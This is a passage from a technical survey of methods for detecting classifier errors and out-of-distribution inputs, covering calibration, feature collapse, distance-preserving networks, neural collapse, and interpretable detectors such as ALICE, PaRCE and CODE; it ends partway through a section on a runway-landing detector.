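Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by stated probability, then averaging the gaps between each bin's average probability and actual frequency, weighted by bin size. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and values nearer zero are better. Researchers usually compute both measures from a classifier's class probabilities, but they apply equally to a detector that gives a probability of error.

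The 200 inputs from the earlier example have an overall error rate of 65/200, or 0.325. The table compares three ways of assigning each input a probability of error.

| Probability of error given to each input | Calibration error | Log-likelihood | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 for every input | 0 | −0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 if familiar, 0.60 if shifted | 0 | −0.44 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
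| 0.49 if right, 0.51 if wrong | 0.49 | −0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated over the 200 inputs but does not rank them. Within each dataset it is off by 0.275, so calibration also needs to be reported separately for each dataset. The probabilities in the second row are calibrated within both datasets but do not distinguish errors from correct predictions in either. The scores in the last row rank every error above every correct prediction, yet have the worst calibration and the worst log-likelihood.

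A score's log-likelihood improves when it separates errors from correct predictions better, but also when its overall level is closer to correct, and the average log-likelihood alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A researcher can use labelled data to correct the level of a score that already ranks inputs well, but adjusting the level of a constant score won't make it rank them.

Calibration is also a poor guide to OOD detection across networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports a Spearman correlation of −0.17 between a classifier's calibration error and its OOD-detection AUROC. Nearly all of this correlation came from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, among which it was −0.33. Two of the other networks had almost the same average AUROC, about 84%, despite calibration errors of 20.4% and 2.5%.

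### Noticing that accuracy has fallen

Measures over whole datasets suit decisions that do not require picking out individual errors. For example, an operator may need to know whether a camera has drifted out of focus, whether to retrain a network, or which of several networks to use at a new site.

The first detector in the 200-input example would be very good at estimating a batch's error rate. If a share $q$ of the batch is shifted, the detector flags that share, and the expected error rate is $0.05 + 0.55q$. A batch with 40% of its inputs flagged should therefore have an error rate of about 27%. The estimate works even though the detector can't rank shifted inputs against each other, because it depends only on how many there are.

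Monitoring a batch by its average score works only while flagged inputs keep the error rate they had when it was measured. A batch of clean simulated radar images would set off an alarm even though the radar networks classify them well. The more dangerous failure occurs with the images of blond men, where average confidence stays high while accuracy falls. A change in average score is therefore best treated as a reason to check the error rate, which the operator can do by labeling a random sample from the batch. If the true error rate is 27%, a sample of 200 will usually give an estimate within about six points of it.

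## Limits set by learned features

Most of the detectors described so far compute their scores from the features the classifier uses for its prediction. If two inputs have the same features, they get the same prediction and the same score. How well these detectors can track error therefore depends on what information about the input the features retain after training.

### Inputs with equal features

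The classifier's prediction and the detector's score both depend on an input $x$ only through its features $h(x)$. Suppose a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bus have equal features, and the classifier labels both "dog". They also get the same score, so any threshold that rejects the bus also rejects the dog. In general, when two inputs have equal features but different true classes, their shared prediction is wrong for at least one of them. If it is right for the other, no score computed from the features can distinguish the error from the correct prediction.

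The limit also applies to MSP, entropy and energy, because they are computed from logits, which are weighted sums of the features. It applies to combinations such as SIRC and ViM as well. A detector can avoid the limit only by using something besides the final features, as GRAM does by using layers from throughout the network.

Suppose 100 test inputs have identical features, and the classifier gets 90 of them right and 10 wrong. A detector must either accept all 100, including the 10 errors, or reject all 100, including the 90 correct predictions. All 900 pairs of an error and a correct prediction have tied scores, so the error-detection AUROC among these inputs is 0.5. At best, a score can indicate that each input has a 10% chance of error.

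That chance is also the best possible basis for a ranking. Define

$$r(h) = P(\text{error} \mid h(x) = h).$$

If one input is drawn at each of two feature vectors, $a$ and $b$, the input at $a$ is the only error with probability $r(a)(1-r(b))$, and the input at $b$ is the only error with probability $r(b)(1-r(a))$. The first probability minus the second is $r(a) - r(b)$, so giving $a$ the higher score orders more pairs correctly than incorrectly exactly when $r(a) > r(b)$. Ranking by $r$ makes the better choice for every pair of feature vectors at once, so no other score computed from the features can have a higher AUROC.

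Even the best score can have an AUROC well below 1. If half the inputs had features with a 10% chance of error and the other half had features with a 50% chance, no detector that uses only these features could have an AUROC above 0.74, the value calculated earlier for a detector that reports the exact risk. Someone looking at the photographs might still spot every error.

In practice, the limit comes from inputs with nearly equal features, since features are long vectors of decimals and those of two real photographs hardly ever match exactly. The usual scores change gradually with the features, so these inputs get similar scores even when their errors differ. A score that changed abruptly could in principle separate them, but learning where it should change would take many labelled errors from that small region of feature space.

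### Unusual features and correct predictions

A distance-based detector can also fail when the features contain the information it needs. For example, suppose a classifier of dogs and cats has only two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Its logits are $2h_1$ for dog and $-2h_1$ for cat, so the final layer does not use $h_2$. The two classes are equally common in the training data. Their features are Gaussian, with mean (2, 0) for dogs and (−2, 0) for cats, and both classes have variance 1 along $h_1$ and 0.25 along $h_2$. The classifier's probabilities are then exactly right for inputs from the training distribution.

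| Photograph | Features | Prediction | MSP | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (2, 0.5) | Dog, right | 0.9997 | 1 |
| Bus with the same features | (2, 0.5) | Dog, wrong | 0.9997 | 1 |
| Overexposed dog | (2, 5) | Dog, right | 0.9997 | 100 |
| Dog resembling a cat | (−0.1, 0) | Cat, wrong | 0.60 | 3.6 |

Overexposure moves the dog's features far along $h_2$, which raises the squared distance from 1 to 100 but leaves the logits and the prediction unchanged. The dog that resembles a cat is a familiar input just on the wrong side of the class boundary. Its distance of 3.6 is ordinary, because about one in six training cats lie further than that from the mean for cats. MSP is clearly low for this dog but not for the bus.

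Real networks have many directions like $h_2$. The softmax probabilities don't change along any direction that all the classes weight equally. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes it has at least 503 such independent directions. If the features followed the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis score, these directions would contribute at least 98% of the average squared distance between a familiar input and its class mean.

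Learned features can still contain useful information. A bus might also have features (2, 5), and if half the inputs with those features were buses, each input with those features would have a 50% chance of error. Distance along $h_2$ is a good detector score only to the extent that the error rate rises with it.

### How feature collapse arises

The usual classification loss depends on the features only through the logits, so training encourages the features to preserve differences between inputs only when those differences help tell the known classes apart.

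In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of their position paper, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the consequences with a small example. They trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

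Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps inputs far from the training data to the same features as training inputs. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with two classes of points on a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and it mapped one point far from both classes to the same place as the training data.

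They also found a more specific cause in deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predictions become less certain as an input becomes less similar to the training data. A function called a kernel measures the similarity, in this case between features that the network computes. The training objective includes the penalty

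$$\log \left| K + \sigma^2 I \right|,$$

where $K$ is the matrix of similarities between the training inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the bars denote a determinant. For two inputs with similarity $k$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the determinant is $1.01^2 - k^2$. The penalty is then 0.02 if $k = 0$ and −3.2 if $k = 0.99$, so the network can reduce it by moving the features closer together. The ordinary softmax loss has no such term. For a standard classifier the explanation is therefore weaker: training doesn't push features together in this way, but it gives the network no reason to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.

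### Preserving distances

One way to prevent collapse is to require that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. Formally, the network $f$ should satisfy a bi-Lipschitz constraint,

$$K_L\, d_I(x, x') \le d_F(f(x), f(x')) \le K_U\, d_I(x, x'),$$

where $d_I$ and $d_F$ are distances between inputs and between features. The lower bound prevents different inputs from getting the same features. The upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a huge change in the features, which would harm generalisation.

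A common method combines residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalization rescales the weights in $g$ so that $g$ stretches distances by at most a chosen factor $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the combined layer multiplies every distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$, so it can't map two different inputs to the same point.

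This guarantee weakens with depth. If $c = 0.5$, ten such layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The lower bound also cannot hold for every possible input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' network reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. Any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same features, so the constraint can hold only approximately, for the images that matter.

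Two deep kernel methods separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.958 when the constraint was applied, and 0.498 and 0.876 when it wasn't. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the constrained versions used a wide residual network and the unconstrained ones used VGG-19, an older architecture without residual connections.

In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) show why a Gaussian process needs such features. They prove that a two-class model's uncertainty is high when an input has little similarity to any training input. They note that the result gives no protection if the kernel overestimates similarity. Collapsed features would cause this overestimate.

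Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, dropped the Gaussian process and trained an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization and residual connections. After training, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and used the resulting density as a confidence score. The table gives OOD-detection AUROCs (in percent) for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over 25 runs.

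| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, standard network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Feature density, constrained network | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |

Both studies measured success with the outlier label. Preserving distances has a drawback under the error label, because the lower bound applies to every change in the input, including changes such as overexposure that may leave the prediction correct. A constraint that keeps the bus away from the dogs in feature space also tends to keep the overexposed dog away from them.

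### Density and ambiguous inputs

Even when density separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, it may not indicate which familiar inputs the classifier will get wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues built a test for this by adding ambiguous handwritten digits, each with several plausible labels, to the MNIST digits. They trained classifiers on the mixture, which they call Dirty-MNIST, and used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs.

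The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older architectures without the constraint, but not in the constrained ResNet-18. Even in the constrained network, however, the densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped. An ambiguous digit, like the earlier blurred photograph of a dog or a cat, can therefore lie in a dense region even though the network has a high chance of misclassifying it.

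Another experiment supports this reading. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST, the feature density of the digits rose, while the digits' softmax entropy stayed roughly the same. More training data puts more examples near an ambiguous digit in feature space, but the digit remains just as ambiguous.

Softmax entropy did distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it took almost any value on the clothing images. Networks trained on the same data could give the same OOD input very different entropies. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use density to measure lack of training data and entropy to measure ambiguity. Their evidence on ambiguity is overlapping distributions, not AUROCs for separating wrong predictions from right ones. It therefore shows that density can miss a source of error, but not how many errors density would miss on ordinary images.

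Modeling feature density more accurately doesn't always improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis score does, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with an identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The fit to familiar data got worse, but OOD-detection AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

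### What Li and colleagues call irreducible errors

Li and colleagues' argument that classifier-based scores measure the wrong thing applies to both feature scores and output scores. Feature scores measure whether an input's features lie far from the training features, and output scores based on the logits measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which known class to choose. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

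Li and colleagues estimated how much information about unfamiliarity the features retain in two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar inputs from those of OOD inputs, then tested it on held-out features. They call this classifier the Oracle because it has OOD examples that a real detector lacks. They treat one minus its AUROC as irreducible error, which no detector using those features can avoid. On the harder datasets, even the Oracle could not clearly separate the two groups.

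The Oracle's error estimates how much error a linear rule would leave, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for it. A more flexible rule, such as one based on Mahalanobis distance, might leave less. If familiar features filled a ball and OOD features formed a shell around it, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The estimate also applies only to one network's final features, and the images themselves may be easy to tell apart.

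Li and colleagues found that features irrelevant to the task are a second source of error. They reduced the features to their main directions of variation, computed from familiar and OOD images together, and kept whichever of 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the Oracle.

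A developer couldn't make this choice of directions in advance, because it uses the OOD test data. For one transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD worsened it on iNaturalist photographs and on Textures, a set of images of surfaces and patterns.

Logit-based scores failed for different reasons. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and the networks were less confident about these than about other familiar images. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks classified striped patterns from Textures as confidently as familiar images, so detection of these patterns was near chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

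### Larger models, hybrid scores and outlier exposure

Li and colleagues then tested several proposed remedies and found that larger networks with more varied pretraining helped. On ImageNet-OOD, the share of images that MSP accepted at that threshold fell from 83.2% for a ResNet-18 to 56.2% for the largest model, ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. But the Oracle's error for this model was still above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse.

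Part of the apparent benefit of pretraining can come from exposure to the test classes. In a comparison of 54 models, MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, even though their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same as that of comparable models. Pretraining had already exposed every layer except the last to the supposedly new classes.

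Li and colleagues built a simple hybrid by adding normalised versions of the Mahalanobis score and MSP. The hybrid improved detection for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM's results were similarly uneven. When two inputs have the same features, each score is the same for both, so the hybrid cannot distinguish them either.

The same applies to an ensemble of final layers on shared features. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) train several final layers to disagree about unlabelled images from other datasets, and use disagreement between the layers as a warning. They say retraining only these layers is enough if the rest of the network is already protected against feature collapse. Without that protection, if the network gave a bus the same features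 as a dog, every final layer would give both the same output, and the layers would disagree no more about the bus than about the dog.

Outlier exposure changes the features as well as the score. The developer adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on those images. With $\alpha$ as the weight of the added images, the loss is

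$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \ln p_i(x')\right],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $y$ is the true class.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with Tiny ImageNet images as the outliers and $\alpha = 0.5$. Detection improved on most new-class datasets but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look nothing like the added images. Accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and by more than 10% on covariate-shifted ones.

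Giving outliers a separate class had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. The network assigned bottles and cans to the outlier class, but not hamsters and mice.

### From outlier labels to error labels

All these experiments use the outlier label, so their conclusions need checking before being applied to error detection. The example of dogs among cats applies fully. Every prediction on a dog is wrong and nearly all the cats are classified correctly, so features that don't separate dogs from cats also don't separate errors from correct predictions. The same is true for striped patterns that get a confident label.

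The irreducible error for detecting new classes cannot be reused as the limit for error detection. It rises when new-class images share features with misclassified familiar images, although a system that rejects both does not need to tell them apart. Features can also separate new classes from familiar ones perfectly and still mix right and wrong predictions on familiar images. Estimating the limit for error detection would require a new Oracle, trained to separate wrong predictions from right ones.

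Criticism of detectors for giving high scores to photographs with several objects mostly no longer applies when the scores are judged by how well they track error. ImageNet records one label for each photograph, so a classifier that is unsure which object to name has a high chance of choosing one that doesn't match the label, and a high score is appropriate. People may reasonably object that naming another object in the picture isn't a mistake, but that is a problem with the labels rather than the detector.

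Li and colleagues also give a language example, using a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, MSP accepted 95.6% of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and high confidence on these pairs is a fault only where the model gets them wrong.

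Outlier exposure lowers classification accuracy, which matters more under the error label because there are more errors to catch. A fair test would use a joint measure such as AUGRC, which could show whether better detection makes up for the worse classifier. Li and colleagues' practical advice on covariate shift fits the error label well. They think it is often better for a network to handle noisy images, or images from a new hospital's equipment, than to flag them, and they point out that designers build networks to keep predictions the same under such changes.

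### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

If the features set the limits, the best score should vary with the kind of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) tested this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, using about twenty scores and several variants of each. They compared VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a vision transformer that they fine-tuned after large-scale pretraining. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the broad categories of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space.

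The researchers followed the FD-Shifts protocol and measured AURC and AUGRC. They tested errors on familiar images separately and removed those errors from the OOD tests. They then ranked the scores and used significance tests to find the top group in each setting, whose scores did not differ significantly from one another.

| Test | Top scores on VGG-13 | Top scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
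| Errors on familiar images | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, generalised entropy |
| Near new classes | Energy, max-logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel reconstruction error |
| Mid and far new classes | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel reconstruction error |

Generalised entropy is a variant of entropy that uses only the largest class probabilities. NNGuide multiplies energy by the input's similarity to confidently classified training images. CTM takes the cosine between the input's features and the final-layer weights of the closest class, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. Kernel reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns of variation in the training features reproduce a new input's features.

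The agreement in the first row matters most for error detection. In both networks, scores computed from class probabilities were best at finding errors on familiar images. FD-Shifts reports the same result, with the Mahalanobis score usually last on such images. The specialised scores did best only on new classes.

The significance tests probably overstate how certain the groupings are, because they treat AURC and AUGRC results as separate observations even though both measures come from the same predictions and scores. Results from repeated runs and different OOD datasets also share training data or networks.

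Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also report the best AUGRC they found with and without Monte Carlo dropout. These are the values for unshifted test images, multiplied by 1,000.

| Training data | Classes | Best without dropout | Best with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 97.1 | 91.4 |

They conclude that dropout gives a more robust warning signal when there are many classes. A better AUGRC alone isn't enough evidence for this, because AUGRC also improves when dropout makes the classifier more accurate, as happened on CIFAR-100 in FD-Shifts.

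AUGRC depends heavily on the share of test images that come from new classes, as AURC did in FD-Shifts. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best value was 163.4 with the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and 287.3 with the 26,032 SVHN images. With a 94% accurate classifier, a perfect detector would get about 133 on CIFAR-100 and 270 on SVHN, so the SVHN result is closer to the best possible.

### Neural collapse

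Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the difference between the two networks by neural collapse, a pattern that can appear in the features of the training data when training continues after the network fits that data almost perfectly. It has four parts:

- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. The cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, so three classes lie 120° apart.
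- The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class mean.
- The classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

Feature collapse, which gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones, differs from neural collapse. Neural collapse could even make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, because familiar features crowd tightly around their class means and an unfamiliar input that lands in a gap between them stands out. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that VGG-13 came close to neural collapse on Tiny ImageNet, where CTM and NNGuide did best. The transformer's features were less collapsed and its weights were less aligned with the class means, so they argue that similarity to a class mean or weight vector was a poorer guide for that model.

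This explanation fits the results but has not yet been tested directly. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs land in the gaps, which feature collapse would prevent. VGG-13 was also close to neural collapse on CIFAR-10, where energy and max-logit did best, so closeness to neural collapse doesn't by itself determine which score works best. The two networks differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that the transformer's pretraining data may have included some of the OOD categories. They conclude that the representation matters more than the scoring rule, but across the 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues studied, the pairing of network and detector accounted for more of the variation than either did alone.

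Complete neural collapse would make errors on familiar images harder to detect if it extended to test images. Every input that the classifier labelled "dog" would then have the same features and so the same score, whether or not it showed a dog. The detector could rank predicted classes by their error rates, but within each predicted class its AUROC would be 0.5. MSP's good results on VGG-13 suggest that the test features had not collapsed that far. Training one architecture to different degrees of collapse and measuring error detection within each predicted class would show how much detection worsens as collapse increases.

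## Detectors built on interpretable features

A distance in feature space counts unusual features that don't affect the prediction, such as those caused by overexposure in a photo of a dog. A detector could instead check for particular features that support the prediction and report which ones are missing. If a missing feature is more closely related to the prediction than a large distance is, this detector's scores should also track error better. Researchers have built several interpretable detectors since 2019, but few have tested whether they track the classifier's errors better than plain distances do.

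### ALICE and the chance of a small error

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define a classifier's competence at an input as the probability that its error there is below a tolerance $\delta$, which the user chooses. The error can be the zero-or-one error label or a graded loss. Without OOD examples they can't estimate how often the classifier is right on OOD inputs, so they set that chance to zero. This gives a lower bound on competence, which they estimate with the ALICE score:

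$$\text{ALICE}(x) = \max_j S_j(x)\, \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{E}(c_j, \hat f(x)) < \delta\big]\; \hat p(c_j \mid x).$$

It has three ingredients:

- $S_j(x)$ estimates whether the input is in-distribution. For each class $j$, Rajendran and LeVine fit a Gaussian to the training inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. $S_j(x)$ is the share of training inputs with a larger Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian than $x$ has.
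- $\hat p(c_j \mid x)$ is the probability of class $j$ according to a second classifier, such as a logistic regression.
- The indicator is 1 if the original classifier's output $\hat f(x)$ would have an error below $\delta$ when the true class is $j$, and 0 otherwise.

For the dog photograph from earlier, the classifier's cross-entropy loss is 0.17 if the animal is a dog, 2.17 if it is a cat and 3.17 if it is a horse. Suppose the largest $S_j$ is 0.9, and the second classifier gives 0.70 to dog, 0.25 to cat and 0.05 to horse. With a tolerance of 1, only "dog" keeps the loss low enough, so the score is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. A tolerance of 2.5 also allows "cat", so the score rises to 0.9 × (0.70 + 0.25) ≈ 0.86. If the target is the error label, the sum is the second classifier's probability for the class the first one predicted, so the score drops if the two classifiers disagree or the features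 are unusual.

The Gaussians and the second classifier can use the activations of any layer. Rajendran and LeVine report results for the last layer before the output because it worked best, and they leave combining layers to future work. A user can see which component lowered the score, but not which visual feature was missing. Rajendran and LeVine use "interpretable" to mean that users can read the score as a probability, and they say they don't try to explain the classifier's decisions.

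Rajendran and LeVine did test ALICE on per-input error. They labeled each test input by whether its actual error was below the tolerance, then used average precision, a form of AUPR, to measure how well the score ranked the low-error inputs first. Low-error inputs were the positives, so a random score gets an average precision roughly equal to their share of the test inputs. The table gives the results with this error label for VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. Trust Score, the distance-based baseline, compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the next most likely class.

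| Training | Accuracy | Softmax | Trust Score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 0.209 | 0.514 | 0.654 | 0.696 |
| 5 epochs | 0.323 | 0.670 | 0.762 | 0.756 |
| 30 epochs | 0.513 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| 100 epochs | 0.536 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.871 |

ALICE beats Trust Score by about four points after one pass through the training data, but by less than one point after 100 passes. On a small set of handwritten digits, Trust Score equalled or beat ALICE for six of seven models. The exception was a model with 14.7% accuracy, for which ALICE scored 0.98 and Trust Score 0.11. ALICE also did better on rare classes when Rajendran and LeVine removed 95% of the training images for half the classes of CIFAR-10. ALICE's extra components therefore seem to help mostly when the classifier is poorly trained.

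ALICE's lead over Trust Score looks much larger when the error is cross-entropy. For a well-trained VGG16, ALICE reached an average precision of 0.978 and Trust Score reached 0.604. But a graded loss like cross-entropy favours scores that use the classifier's own probabilities, and softmax confidence also reached 0.975. Without its indicator, which calculates the loss from those probabilities, ALICE fell to 0.086.

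Rajendran and LeVine also ran a test with outlier labels, in which ALICE scored 0.970 and Trust Score 0.833 on an equal mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For this test they defined the error as zero for any input from a known class. The indicator is then always 1 and the class probabilities add up to 1, which leaves only the distance part of the formula, so the result is evidence for the Mahalanobis distance on that pair of datasets and not for the combined score.

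These results are now mainly of historical interest because the best CIFAR-100 classifier in the table was right about half the time, while the transformer in FD-Shifts was right on 91.6% of the test images.

### PaRCE: reconstruction error instead of distance

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, keep ALICE's lower bound but judge familiarity by how well an autoencoder rebuilds the image. Its encoder has the same architecture as the classifier. If $\ell(x)$ is the reconstruction loss, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of that loss on held-out images of class $c$, the score is

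$$\hat\rho(x) = p_{\hat y}(x) \sum_c p_c(x)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell(x) - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right],$$

where $p_{\hat y}$ is MSP and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bracket falls from near 1 to near 0 as the loss grows, and equals one half when the loss is $2\mu_c + z\sigma_c$. Pohland and Tomlin choose $z$ so that the average score on familiar held-out images matches the classifier's accuracy. This calibrates the average score, not the ranking.

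The tests of PaRCE used both kinds of label and three datasets meant to resemble robot navigation. The OOD images showed moonscapes with astronauts and structures, 20 km/h speed-limit signs, and views around a park pavilion, none of which appeared in training. The table gives AUROCs for separating correctly classified familiar images from misclassified familiar images and from OOD images.

| Score | Moon, errors | Moon, OOD | Signs, errors | Signs, OOD | Park, errors | Park, OOD |
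|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

PaRCE found errors better than both distances on the moon and sign images. But PaRCE multiplies MSP by an estimate of familiarity, and MSP alone did as well or better on errors in all three datasets. The familiarity estimate helped with OOD images but mostly hurt the overall ranking of errors on familiar images. It did help when the goal was to catch 95% of the errors on moon images, which required flagging 59% of the correct predictions with PaRCE and all of them with MSP.

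In another test, Pohland and Tomlin changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation or noise of familiar images and grouped the changes by the classifier's accuracy on the resulting images. PaRCE separated high-accuracy changes from low-accuracy ones with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87, higher than the other methods. But the labels describe groups of images, not single predictions, so a score that only measured distortion strength could do well.

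PaRCE can also show the user which part of an image is unfamiliar. A second network fills in each region from its surroundings, and regions it reconstructs poorly are marked as suspect. The maps separated unfamiliar pixels from those of familiar images with AUROCs of 0.98 for the moon images, 0.89 for the sign images and 0.74 for the park images. These AUROCs measure how well the maps locate unfamiliar content, such as the astronaut, but don't show whether that content made the classifier fail.

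### Looking for patterns of the predicted class

Xu-Darme and colleagues introduced a detector called CODE in 2023, along with their benchmark of gradually distorted images. CODE comes closer to identifying a missing feature. It uses the classifier's last convolutional layer, which has a separate feature vector for each region of the image.

For each class, training produces four or six pattern detectors, which are vectors that CODE compares with the features of every region. One part of the training objective rewards a pattern detector for responding strongly in a single small area of each training image of its class, and another discourages several pattern detectors from responding to the same place. Nobody chooses the patterns in advance, and different classes may share one, such as a wheel for cars and buses.

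Let $H_{c,i}(x)$ be the strongest match for pattern $i$ of class $c$ anywhere in the image, and let $\mu_{c,i}$ and $\sigma_{c,i}$ be the mean and standard deviation of that match on training images of the class. With $m$ patterns per class, the confidence score is

$$C(x) = \sum_c p_c(x)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(H_{c,i}(x) - \mu_{c,i})/\sigma_{c,i}}}.$$

Suppose the matches for four dog patterns are 0, 1, −0.5 and −3 standard deviations from their means. The patterns then score 0.50, 0.73, 0.38 and 0.05, for an average of 0.41. If patterns scoring above 0.3 count as present, CODE highlights the first three in the photograph and shows them beside reference images from the training data. The user can see that the fourth is missing.

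This explanation covers only the predicted class, so it omits the other classes, which also contribute to the score and improve detection. When Xu-Darme and colleagues removed the other classes from the score, its AUROC for far-OOD images on ImageNet fell from 84.4% to 77.3%.

On the standard OOD test, CODE was no better than much simpler scores. Averaged over four training datasets, its AUROC was 80.0% on near-OOD data and 86.8% on far-OOD data. MSP reached 81.9% and 87.9%, and the nearest-neighbour distance reached 86.9% and 92.4%.

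*Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version, which worked best when all the training images were alike. With bird photographs as familiar data and cars as OOD, patterns shared by all the birds gave an AUROC of 99.1%, against 98.8% for MSP. With the 101 varied categories of Caltech-101 as familiar data and birds as OOD, class-specific patterns reached only 72.7%, against 87.2% for MSP. Blurring bird photographs raised the average confidence with a ResNet-50 but lowered it with VGG19.

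Xu-Darme and colleagues tested both versions on outlier labels and on average confidence under increasing distortion, but not on per-input error. CODE could plausibly catch some errors, because if the classifier labels a dog "cat", CODE checks mainly for cat patterns, and their absence would be a good reason to doubt the label. But if the features that CODE shares with the classifier make the dog resemble a cat, CODE may detect cat patterns too.

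### Missing runway features

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a detector for a network that estimates the positions of four runway keypoints in an image taken during an aircraft's approach. A landing system can use these positions to calculate where the aircraft is. The detector checks for features that the network's output layer relies on.

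The network is a vision transformer that computes 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches. For each keypoint, the output layer gives every patch a weight and takes the weighted average of the patch positions. The output layer has only about 1,500 parameters, so the patch features must already encode nearly everything needed to locate the keypoints.

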